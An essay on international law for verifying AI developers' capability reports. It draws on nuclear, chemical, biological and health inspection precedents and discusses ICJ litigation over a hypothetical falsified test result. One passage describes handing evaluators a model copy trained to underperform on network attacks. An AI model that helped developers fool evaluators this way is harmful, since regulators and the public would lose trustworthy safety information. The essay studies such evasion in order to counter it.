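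Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called for regulation in writing, with similar proposals. But Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call in November, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that supports regulation in general may still reject a particular text, so a binding duty to report bad results will be a better test of how much regulation developers will accept.

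### Trade secrets

A full test record may reveal how D trains its models or what they still can't do, and both would be valuable to competitors. This justifies keeping the record confidential, and regulators in other industries already receive valuable secrets. For example, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires governments to protect certain undisclosed test data that companies must submit to get new medicines approved.

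The objection is stronger when regulators share the reports abroad. If 30 governments hold D's records, a thief only needs to break into the least secure government's systems. The eighth clause should therefore let State A send every party the result and the test conditions, but restrict the most sensitive details to regulators that can store them safely.

Some foreign governments also own or support D's competitors, and State A could not be sure that those governments would keep D's secrets from those companies. A treaty could punish officials who leaked the reports, but enforcement would again depend on a government prosecuting its own officials.

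### Time

A treaty may come too late to matter. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, said of the September call that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States should instead enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

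The record partly supports him. MARPOL was first adopted in 1973 and took a decade to enter into force, and the Council of Europe's convention had still not entered into force more than two years after it opened for signature. The OECD's convention took only about 14 months, but the United States had spent much of the previous two decades trying to get other countries to agree.

Spielkamp is right that governments shouldn't wait for a treaty. The European Commission can already demand test records from developers that sell in the EU, and under the AI Act's timetable its power to fine them began in August 2026. If it uses these powers, treaty negotiators will learn which questions produce useful answers and how developers try to avoid answering. But EU enforcement would still give State B no right to see the results.

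## How false declarations to international bodies have been found out

A law against false reports can deter lying only if someone can detect the lies. International bodies have faced this problem for decades with nuclear material, chemical weapons, biological weapons and epidemics, and in each area at least one government hid something serious.

| Regime | What a state must declare | Who checks | How the main falsehoods came out |
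|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | All its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | International inspectors | Samples, satellite images, intelligence, defectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its chemical weapons and the plants that made them | International inspectors | Samples, further attacks, a new government |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing under the treaty itself; since 1986 the parties have promised yearly reports | Nobody | Defectors, medical records, a new government |
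| International Health Regulations | Events that may become an international health emergency | The World Health Organization (WHO), which can ask but not inspect | Doctors, local notices, online reports |

Detection worked best when the state had to declare something specific, outsiders had evidence that the state didn't control, and inspectors could follow up on a discrepancy. The inspectors also needed a body to which they could report a state's refusal.

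### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state gives the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the report with what they find. For about twenty years, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared facilities.

Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment for a bomb in other buildings at the centre and at sites Iraq had never declared.

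The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. In June, inspectors acting on intelligence photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, and the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. More came out in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents, which it said he had hidden on a chicken farm.

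In 2003 the United States wrongly claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and was lying about it. IAEA inspectors found no evidence of this and established that documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no revived programme. Inspectors therefore need to be able to confirm honest declarations as well as expose false ones. If State B wrongly accuses Developer D of hiding a result, D should have some way to prove that it did not.

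### North Korea's plutonium

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the process. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared the two to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch indicated that there was plutonium North Korea hadn't declared and waste the inspectors hadn't seen. The samples also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, not once.

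Plutonium carries a record of when someone separated it. Reprocessing removes americium, another element, from the plutonium. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, then decays into new americium with a half-life of about 14 years. After $t$ years, the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is

$$2^{t/14} - 1$$

or about 5% after one year and 16% after three. If all the plutonium came from one operation in 1990, every sample should give the same date. North Korea could control what its officials told the inspectors, but it couldn't change the rate of decay.

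The waste was much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix said that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992, IAEA officials visited a suspected waste building and saw a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now concealed. At another site, someone had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees. The images came from the United States, according to the United Nations.

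North Korea said that both sites were military and objected to the use of information from another country. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the Agency's answer that it could not ignore the information because its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. Without those samples, the IAEA would have found its request much harder to defend, because its only evidence would have been pictures from North Korea's main adversary.

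In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the IAEA had never used for an undeclared site. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in breach and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

The Board needed to show only that North Korea had denied the access it owed, and that the IAEA therefore could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It did not have to prove how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, and Blix admitted that the analysis could not distinguish grams from kilograms. An AI treaty should likewise make it a breach for D to refuse to open its test logs after a specific discrepancy has appeared. A regulator could then prove its case without the contents of the logs.

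Detecting that North Korea's declaration was false did not stop the country from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. Ten years before the test, Blix (1996) reported in a letter to the Security Council that there had been no progress on preserving the information needed to check the original declaration.

### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. In the hypothetical case, D's report is incorrect in version one and incomplete in version two. Iraq's declaration of its reactor fuel was incomplete in the same way.

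After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA began to look for undeclared material and to assess a country's nuclear programme as a whole, not one facility at a time. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the IAEA's board and General Conference reaffirmed between 1991 and 1993 that the Agency had the right and the obligation to check that countries' declarations were complete.

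Some lawyers dispute this. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls it a revisionist reading of the standard safeguards agreement, one that emerged after the Gulf War and that the United States promoted. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, has the better argument on the text. The agreement applies safeguards to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, and its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material a state had reported. But the critics can point to about two decades in which the IAEA mostly acted as if its task were narrower.

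A legal right to check that a declaration is complete is of limited use without the access needed to check it. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places in the states that accept it. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, known as the "broader conclusion", only if the state has both the standard safeguards agreement and the protocol.

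Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by requiring declarations to be "complete" and defining the word. For D, a complete declaration would cover every dangerous-capability test of every model above an agreed size, including models D uses only internally. An inspector allowed to check only the tests D has listed would not find a test that D left out.

### Syria's amended declaration

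Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus. A new party has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and production plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation destroyed them.

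The inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration by comparing it with samples, documents and interviews. The UN Security Council later heard that the Syrian government had submitted 20 amendments by the time Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Even after these amendments, the OPCW could not call the declaration accurate and complete. This suggests that the government was adjusting it to match what inspectors had already discovered, rather than making the few corrections that would be normal for a long inventory.

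The most damaging evidence against Syria's declaration came from further chemical attacks. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017, along with any remaining chemical weapons. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

Assad's fall gave inspectors a fuller view of Syria's chemical weapons programme. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 the OPCW's teams had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. Samples from deteriorated, buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. That month inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents at several sites.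 At another location, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

Syria's new government amended the country's declaration in June. The amendment added a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to a briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026) notes that the bombs were unfilled and that 19 of the 26 issues inspectors had raised since 2014 were still open. In November the OPCW's director-general reported that a team had identified more equipment probably linked to making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing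 Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

At the same UN briefing, Russia accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the Syrian case for more than ten years to apply political pressure. The discoveries of 2026 make this hard to believe, because inspectors had suspected undeclared weapons and then found some.

Still, the inspectors needed more than a decade and a change of government. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Romania in 1992, when the new government told the IAEA that the old one had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1985. AI developers go through similar changes when employees leave, founders fall out or another company buys them. The proposed duty to keep test records for five years would be useful mainly at such moments, when someone with no reason to protect the old management gains access to the records.

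### Soviet anthrax

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but they gave no one the job of checking it.

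The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter in 1980, but it had no right to visit the city, and some respected American scientists found the meat explanation plausible.

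People inside the system exposed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had secretly kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, which showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Researchers led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending from the military site in the direction the wind blew on a single day, 2 April 1979.

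This case is the closest to AI. A laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and a small sample can grow into a large stock, so counting material reveals little. The surviving evidence was a record of what had happened, kept by people who had not intended to publish it. D's engineer, with a log of the 6 successes in 10, would be in a similar position to the pathologists.

Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American biotechnology companies. AI developers are likely to make the same two arguments.

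### Outbreaks that others reported

Until 2005 the International Health Regulations required states to notify the WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. They therefore did not require China to report the new form of pneumonia, later called SARS, that appeared in the south of the country in late 2002. A message about deaths in Guangzhou reached ProMED, an email network for disease specialists, on 10 February 2003. China reported 305 cases the next day.

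In early April 2003 China's health minister put the number of SARS cases in Beijing at 12. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one military hospital had about 60. On 20 April the government raised the city's count to 339 and dismissed the minister.

The revised regulations no longer depend on a fixed list of diseases. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The WHO can also use unofficial reports and ask the state to verify them, and the state should give a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate, the WHO may tell other governments what it knows when the risk justifies it.

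The WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from public sources. On 31 December 2019 its office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and the disease-reporting service ProMED carried a report about the outbreak. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. But it could not inspect Wuhan's hospitals, and the International Health Regulations contain no penalty for a slow or incomplete answer.

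An AI incident system could use both methods. A short set of questions would stay useful longer than a list of dangerous abilities, and a right to act on unofficial reports would make governments less dependent on notices like OpenAI's late email about the Medicare breach.

### The same parts for AI

| Part of the check | Nuclear safeguards | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A defined declaration | Initial report of all nuclear material | List of all large models and all dangerous-capability tests, with results |
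| Independent evidence | Samples, satellite images, intelligence | Outside tests, records of computing use, employees' reports |
| A right to follow up | Special inspection | Access to test logs, staff and the model itself |
| A body to refer the matter to | IAEA board, then the Security Council | National regulators |

Governments have made the most progress on declarations. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes a model meets this threshold if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must also document the computing power it used, and the Commission can follow up by demanding records and evaluating the model.

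Outside testing depends more on the developer's consent. British and American government institutes test some models before release under voluntary agreements, and METR and other private organisations do similar work. These testers can contradict a developer's figure, but the developer usually chooses which model they receive and for how long. The developer may also control what they publish, as OpenAI could with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

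An embedded evaluator would work inside the developer for months, with access to its unreleased models and internal records. In version two, an embedded evaluator at D could have watched the first test and asked why it was missing from the report. But outsiders who share an office with D's staff may gradually begin to think like them. The American nuclear regulator sensibly guards against this by keeping its own inspectors at each power plant, paying them itself and normally moving them after at most seven years. An evaluator whom D pays and can dismiss would be much less independent.

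Employees can report things that evaluators never see. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But these laws are designed for reports to the developer's own managers or to domestic authorities, so an engineer at D who sent the 6 in 10 result to State B's embassy would probably have no such protection and might be breaking trade secret law. A treaty could fix this by protecting reports to a named international body.

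No international body can yet demand a developer's test logs. China proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues for giving it treaty powers, including a facility to evaluate the most advanced models. The article recommends starting with a general convention and adding stricter protocols later, partly because the IAEA's statute took years to conclude. It also recommends restricting the organisation to civilian AI, which would exclude any model a government classed as military.

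### What computing records can show

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few manufacturers. Many researchers therefore regard chips as the best equivalent of nuclear material. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and an inspector could repeat parts of it to check that the snapshots matched. The plan would also need a register of chips, so that nobody could train a model on chips unknown to inspectors.

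Inspectors could detect a large secret training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose D has 100,000 chips and uses 1% of them for a secret training run. If an inspector examines the records of 300 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. But if D used only 8 chips for its first test of the network attack, the same inspection would have about a 2% chance of finding one of them. Checking computing records is therefore much more likely to reveal a hidden model than a hidden test. To find the test, an inspector would do better to check the test software's logs and interview the engineer.

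*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a system based on this kind of monitoring. It aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, which goes far beyond honest reporting, and its drafters acknowledge that they are not experts in international law. But its reporting rules are unusually specific. States would have to report any training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations before it began, hand over the training code and provide copies of the model on request. Larger runs would be illegal. States would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in declared facilities, and a majority of a 15-member council could order a challenge inspection.

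The 16-chip limit makes sense for training. An H100 can perform at most about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second by the draft's measure, so 16 of them would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or two years at full speed, to reach the prohibited level. They could reach the reporting threshold in about a week. The limit is much less useful against someone who already has a trained model, because running a model takes far less computing power than creating it. A group with a stolen copy of D's model could attack hospitals from an undeclared room with 16 chips.

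Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of another party at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. A state that requests one publicly accuses another and risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. Routine access, which involves no accusation, is likely to be more useful.

### Copies, changes and tests

North Korea could not make plutonium without producing waste, but D can copy a model onto a few disks without leaving any physical trace. D can then train the copy to perform badly at network attacks and give it to the evaluators. Their result would be accurate for the copy but would not show what the original can do.

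A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, helps with part of this problem because it changes if even one number in them changes. An evaluator could take the model directly from D's servers, record its fingerprint and later check that customers were using the same model. But a fingerprint can't show that D has no other copies. It also can't show whether a change was important, since a harmless repair and a dangerous new ability would both produce a different code.

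A model's capabilities can also change after testing. In June, better software made D's model much better at attacking networks, though the model itself had not changed. Empty bombs in a Syrian warehouse do not become more dangerous in this way. A yearly declaration, as under the Biological Weapons Convention, would soon be out of date. The health regulations are a better precedent, because under them a new event triggers a new duty to report.

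The hardest difference between inspecting nuclear material and testing an AI model is that whether the model shows an ability depends on how testers try to draw it out. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but even with unrestricted access, an evaluator could not certify that D's model is incapable of attacking a hospital.

This objection is strong against verifying abilities but much weaker against verifying honesty. Whether D ran a test in March, which tools it used and what result it got are facts about the past, like the number of times North Korea reprocessed its fuel, and they do not change when someone invents a better test. A treaty should therefore require D to declare its tests and results, and treat D's conclusion about what the model can do as an opinion that others may check.

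Declarations about AI are also easier to check in one way than those made under the older regimes, because several institutes can test identical copies of a model at the same time without using it up, and can repeat the test next year with better tools. If three of them get 6 in 10 and D reports 1 in 10, D will have to explain the difference. This requires D to give them access to the model, either voluntarily or because the law compels it.

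The states with the most to reveal may be the least willing to accept such checks. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary safeguards, so the strictest inspections apply to everyone else. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation said on the *Global Dispatches* podcast that some developing countries had suspected AI safety of becoming another non-proliferation treaty that would block their access to the technology. Copying the nuclear model too closely would justify that suspicion and exempt the countries where most leading developers work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect, because it required both the United States and Russia to declare their stockpiles and let inspectors watch them being destroyed.

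## What a misled state could do about it

Suppose criminals use Developer D's model to shut down a hospital in State B. A former engineer at D then tells a newspaper that the model succeeded in 6 of 10 test attacks, and that State A's regulator knew this when it gave State B a figure of 1 in 10. The two states had a binding agreement to exchange test results, so State A has probably broken international law. State B would still have to find a court that can hear its complaint, prove what State A knew, and show what harm the false figure caused.

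### Finding a court

The International Court of Justice needs State A's consent to hear the case. State A might have given it in a general declaration, as Cameroon and Nigeria did. Tomuschat (2019), in *Article 36*, also lists agreements to refer a particular dispute to the Court and treaties that send disputes there as forms of consent.

Declarations work reciprocally. According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a state that has made one can sue others that have accepted the same obligation, so State B needs its own declaration before it can rely on State A's. State A may also rely on any exclusion in State B's declaration. In 1957 Norway defeated a French claim over unpaid loans by relying on an exclusion in France's declaration.

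The United States accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew its acceptance in 1985, after the Court decided it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for the contras. The People's Republic of China has never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, and in 1972 it disowned a declaration by the previous Chinese government. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, which records changes up to March 2026, shows no declaration by either country.

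Britain does accept the Court's jurisdiction, but with large exclusions. Its current declaration, in the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes disputes with any present or former member of the Commonwealth, so Australia, India and Nigeria could not use it. Other states must give Britain six months' written notice before they sue, but Britain can change its exclusions with immediate effect. State B's notice would therefore give Britain six months to exclude disputes about AI.

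Britain has previously narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction after being sued. The Marshall Islands sued it in 2014 for failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament. The Court dismissed the case in October 2016 by the President's casting vote, because it found that the two states had no legal dispute when the case began. In February 2017 Britain excluded almost all disputes about nuclear weapons. BASIC's *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction over its nuclear weapons* points out that the exclusion would apply even if Britain fired a nuclear weapon at a state that had none.

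State B could also file its case and invite State A to consent afterwards. Albania consented in the *Corfu Channel* case, and France has done so twice this century, but a state that has lied has little reason to agree. In September 2026 Vanuatu tried this against France over two uninhabited islands. Reuters' *Vanuatu Tries to Raise Island Dispute with France to Top UN Court* quotes the Court's statement that it would take no action "unless and until France consents".

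### Treaty clauses that confer jurisdiction

State B would do better to settle the matter in advance, with a clause in the agreement. The Genocide Convention has such a clause, which allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar. The Montreal Convention of 1971, on attacks against civil aircraft, has a slower version. A party must first ask for arbitration, and may go to the Court if the two sides can't agree within six months on how to organise it. Libya used this clause in 1992 against Britain and the United States, which were demanding that it hand over two Libyans suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. It sued only a month and a half after asking for arbitration, and one judge would have rejected its request for an urgent order for that reason alone, according to the United Nations.

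The Council of Europe's AI convention sends disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties choose, so it would not bring State A before the Court. The nine treaty clauses proposed earlier would need a tenth:

*Any party may take a dispute about this treaty, including a dispute about whether a report was honest, to the International Court of Justice if negotiations have not settled it within 90 days. No party may opt out of this clause.*

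A ban on opting out of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction matters because the United States and China both joined the Genocide Convention but opted out of its clause on the Court. But both countries may refuse to join a treaty with such a ban. Negotiators could instead offer confidential arbitration, which a government worried about its secrets might find easier to accept.

### Who may sue

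State B has standing, the right to bring a particular claim, because State A owed it the reports. Standing is harder to establish for a state that was not directly harmed. State B might depend on State A for defence or trade and not dare to sue, so a distant State C might want to sue in its place.

The Gambia was in State C's position. It is in West Africa, and the Rohingya victims were not its nationals. Bangladesh, which had taken in hundreds of thousands of refugees, had opted out of the Court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention. The International Court of Justice (2022) let The Gambia's case proceed because all parties to that Convention have a common interest in preventing genocide. Each party owes its obligations to all the others, and any of them can complain of a breach. The Court observed that if only the victims' state of nationality could sue, often no state would be able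 to, because victims of genocide are often nationals of the accused state.

This rule determines who may complain about a breach, but State C would still have to identify a duty that State A had broken. It couldn't rely on the agreement between State A and State B because it isn't a party to it. Under a treaty with many parties, State C would have to show that the duty of honest reporting protects a common interest and isn't just owed between pairs of states. An AI treaty could settle this by stating that each party owes the duty to all the others.

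The 2022 judgment also shows how State B could establish that a dispute exists. Myanmar argued that there was none because it had never rejected The Gambia's specific claims. The Gambia had sent it a diplomatic note on 11 October 2019 and sued a month later without receiving an answer. The Court inferred from Myanmar's silence and other circumstances that Myanmar rejected the claims. State B should therefore send State A a note that gives both figures and names the obligation it thinks State A has broken. It could then avoid the Marshall Islands' mistake, and State A couldn't block the case by refusing to reply.

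### Proving what State A knew

State A's lawyers would probably start from the rule that tribunals do not presume bad faith. Arbitrators applied it in 1957, when Spain feared that France would abuse its control over water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees. State B must therefore prove that State A's officials knew the figure was false, and most of the evidence is in State A.

Britain had the same difficulty in *Corfu Channel*. The Court refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters, and it left the burden of proof on Britain. But a state that controls the place where something happened also controls the evidence, so the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Indirect evidence carries special weight when several connected facts lead logically to one conclusion, but it must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

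The Court relied on several connected facts. Albania kept a close watch on the strait and had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to use it. Naval experts appointed by the Court visited the coast and concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. After the explosions, Albania did not investigate who had laid them. The Court was much more cautious about a former Yugoslav naval officer who testified that he had seen Yugoslav ships loading mines. It treated his secondhand claims as mere allegation and found his evidence too weak for such a serious charge against Yugoslavia.

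D's former engineer could have the same problem as that officer. She can testify about the test she ran, but if she only heard from a colleague that the regulator knew the result, State B needs more. Suppose it could establish the following:

- D's log shows that it sent a file to the regulator the day after the successful test.
- The regulator's own experts met D's security team that week.
- State A's health ministry ordered urgent protection for its own hospitals ten days later.
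- The regulator then sent State B the figure of 1 in 10.

The third fact would be the most damaging, because a government that believed the lower figure would have had less reason to hurry. Together the four facts suggest that State A knew the figure was wrong, although it could reply that the ministry was responding to some other threat. If State B's experts test the model now and get 6 in 10, that would show the old figure was wrong, but not that anyone in State A knew it.

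The Court took a similar approach in November 2026, when it held that Myanmar had committed genocide. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the Court drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had controlled the information, refused access to investigators or failed to investigate. The Court did not lower the standard of proof or reverse the burden. Six of the fifteen judges dissented from the finding of genocide because they thought the majority hadn't excluded other reasonable explanations. State B should expect the same disagreement about any case that relies on inference.

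Akin also notes that the Court has preferred records made at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge over evidence that a party prepared for the lawsuit. Test logs are such records, which is another reason for the proposed duty to keep them for five years.

### Secret documents

In *Corfu Channel* the Court also had to decide whether the British warships' passage through Albanian waters was innocent. It asked Britain for the naval orders behind the voyage. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court said it couldn't know what the orders contained, but it did not let the refusal change the conclusions it drew from the actual events. It found the passage innocent.

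State A could therefore refuse to produce D's logs by citing national security, and the Court might not hold the refusal against it. The Court's statute lets it ask for documents and formally note a refusal, but not seize them. The refusal would harm State A more if other evidence already pointed towards a lie. Britain's ships had passed in full view of the coast, so the Court could judge their behaviour without the orders. But nobody outside D and State A saw the test, so without the logs the Court would have little other evidence.

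State A can also offer the excuse that it doesn't have the logs because they are D's private property. This excuse is weak if State A's law lets its regulator demand the logs, and stronger if D is beyond the regulator's powers. The Court can't order D to do anything, since only states can be parties to its cases.

State B might get the logs through a national court. American law allows federal judges to order people and companies in the United States to produce evidence for use in foreign or international proceedings. The Gambia used this law in 2020 to ask for Facebook's records about Myanmar officials. A magistrate judge ordered disclosure in 2021, but a more senior judge reversed the part that covered private communications, because an American privacy statute protected them. D's test logs are its own business records, so that statute would be less of an obstacle than it was for The Gambia,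 but trade secrets would be a greater one. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court found a coordinated military network on Facebook and used this finding in assessing Myanmar's intent.

State B should also ask at once for provisional measures, which are binding orders the Court can make before it decides a case. It could ask the Court to order State A to preserve the logs, including those D holds. The Gambia obtained an order to preserve evidence in January 2020, 73 days after it sued. Myanmar disobeyed it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The order therefore gave The Gambia another breach to complain about but did not save all the evidence.

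### What State B would win

If State B won, it would at least get a declaration that State A had broken its obligation. The Court thought this sufficient in *Pulp Mills*. Djibouti got the same in 2008, after France refused to hand over a judge's investigation file, partly for security reasons. The Court held that France had wide discretion to refuse, but had to use that discretion in good faith and give reasons, and that it hadn't explained its refusal properly. The Court didn't order France to hand over the file.

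A declaration would have some value for State B, although it wouldn't pay for the hospital. It would settle publicly which government had told the truth, and other governments could use it when deciding whether to trust State A's reports.

An order to perform the agreement would often be more useful. If State A is still withholding the results, its breach is continuing, and the Court can order it to stop. State A would then have to correct the figure and send the test results it owes. The order would help most if it came quickly, but the Court is slow. The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment. The Mail & Guardian reported that the last written pleading in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, which began in December 2023, is not due until May 2029. D would replace its model several times during a case that long.

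State B could also ask for a guarantee that State A won't do it again. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) explains that the Court used to presume that a state would not repeat conduct the Court had declared unlawful, except where the state had openly defied its orders. In the Myanmar case, the Court did not mention this presumption. It considered the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition, and pointed to the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denials. One false capability report is far less serious, so the Court would probably still trust State A not to repeat it unless State A kept defending the false figure. Even in the Myanmar case, the Court refused to order that the Rohingya receive citizenship. It would be similarly reluctant to tell State A how to run its regulator.

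The same judgment helps State C. The Court ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured, which EJIL: Talk! notes it had never done before. The reparation was for the benefit of the victims, so if a common duty existed, State C might be able to seek compensation for people harmed in State B.

### Why a false report is hard to connect to the damage

Compensation requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the loss. A false report harms State B only if it affects what State B does or fails to do and a criminal attacks.

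Suppose that better protection would have cut the model's success rate against the hospital from 60% to 20% for each attempt, and that the criminals made five independent attempts. Without the protection, their chance of succeeding at least once was about 99%, as calculated earlier. With it, the chance would have been

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The false report therefore raised the hospital's risk by about half. But of every 99 hospitals that suffered a successful attack without the protection, 67 would have suffered one even with it. The chance that the protection would have saved this hospital is therefore 32 in 99, or about a third. If there was an 80% chance that State B would have bought the protection after an honest report, the chance that an honest report would have prevented the attack falls to about a quarter.

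In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide. But it awarded no compensation, because it could not say with sufficient certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done what the law required. The Court might take the same approach here, in which case State B would receive no compensation even though State A's lie made the attack much more likely to succeed.

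The Court has been more flexible since. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for a war that had destroyed much of the evidence, and based the amount partly on estimates. In the district Uganda had occupied, the Court made Uganda show that particular injuries were not its fault. State A didn't occupy State B, so this reversal of the burden of proof wouldn't apply automatically. A treaty could reverse the burden too, or set a fixed payment for each false report so that nobody had to prove what would have happened without it.

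State B might also claim smaller losses that are easier to trace to the report. For example, it may have cancelled a security contract on the day it received the figure and later paid more to renew it.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take to make another state stop wronging it. Just Security lists countermeasures beside courts and the Security Council as ways to compel a state that has broken international law. For instance, if State B had promised State A data about attacks on its networks, it could suspend that promise until State A corrected its report. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the main conditions:

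1. State A must actually have broken an obligation it owed to State B. If it had honestly passed on D's lie, State B's response could itself be unlawful.
2. State B must first call on State A to comply, then give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate. It may act sooner if it urgently needs to protect its rights.
3. The purpose must be to make State A comply, not to punish it, and State B should choose measures that it can reverse.
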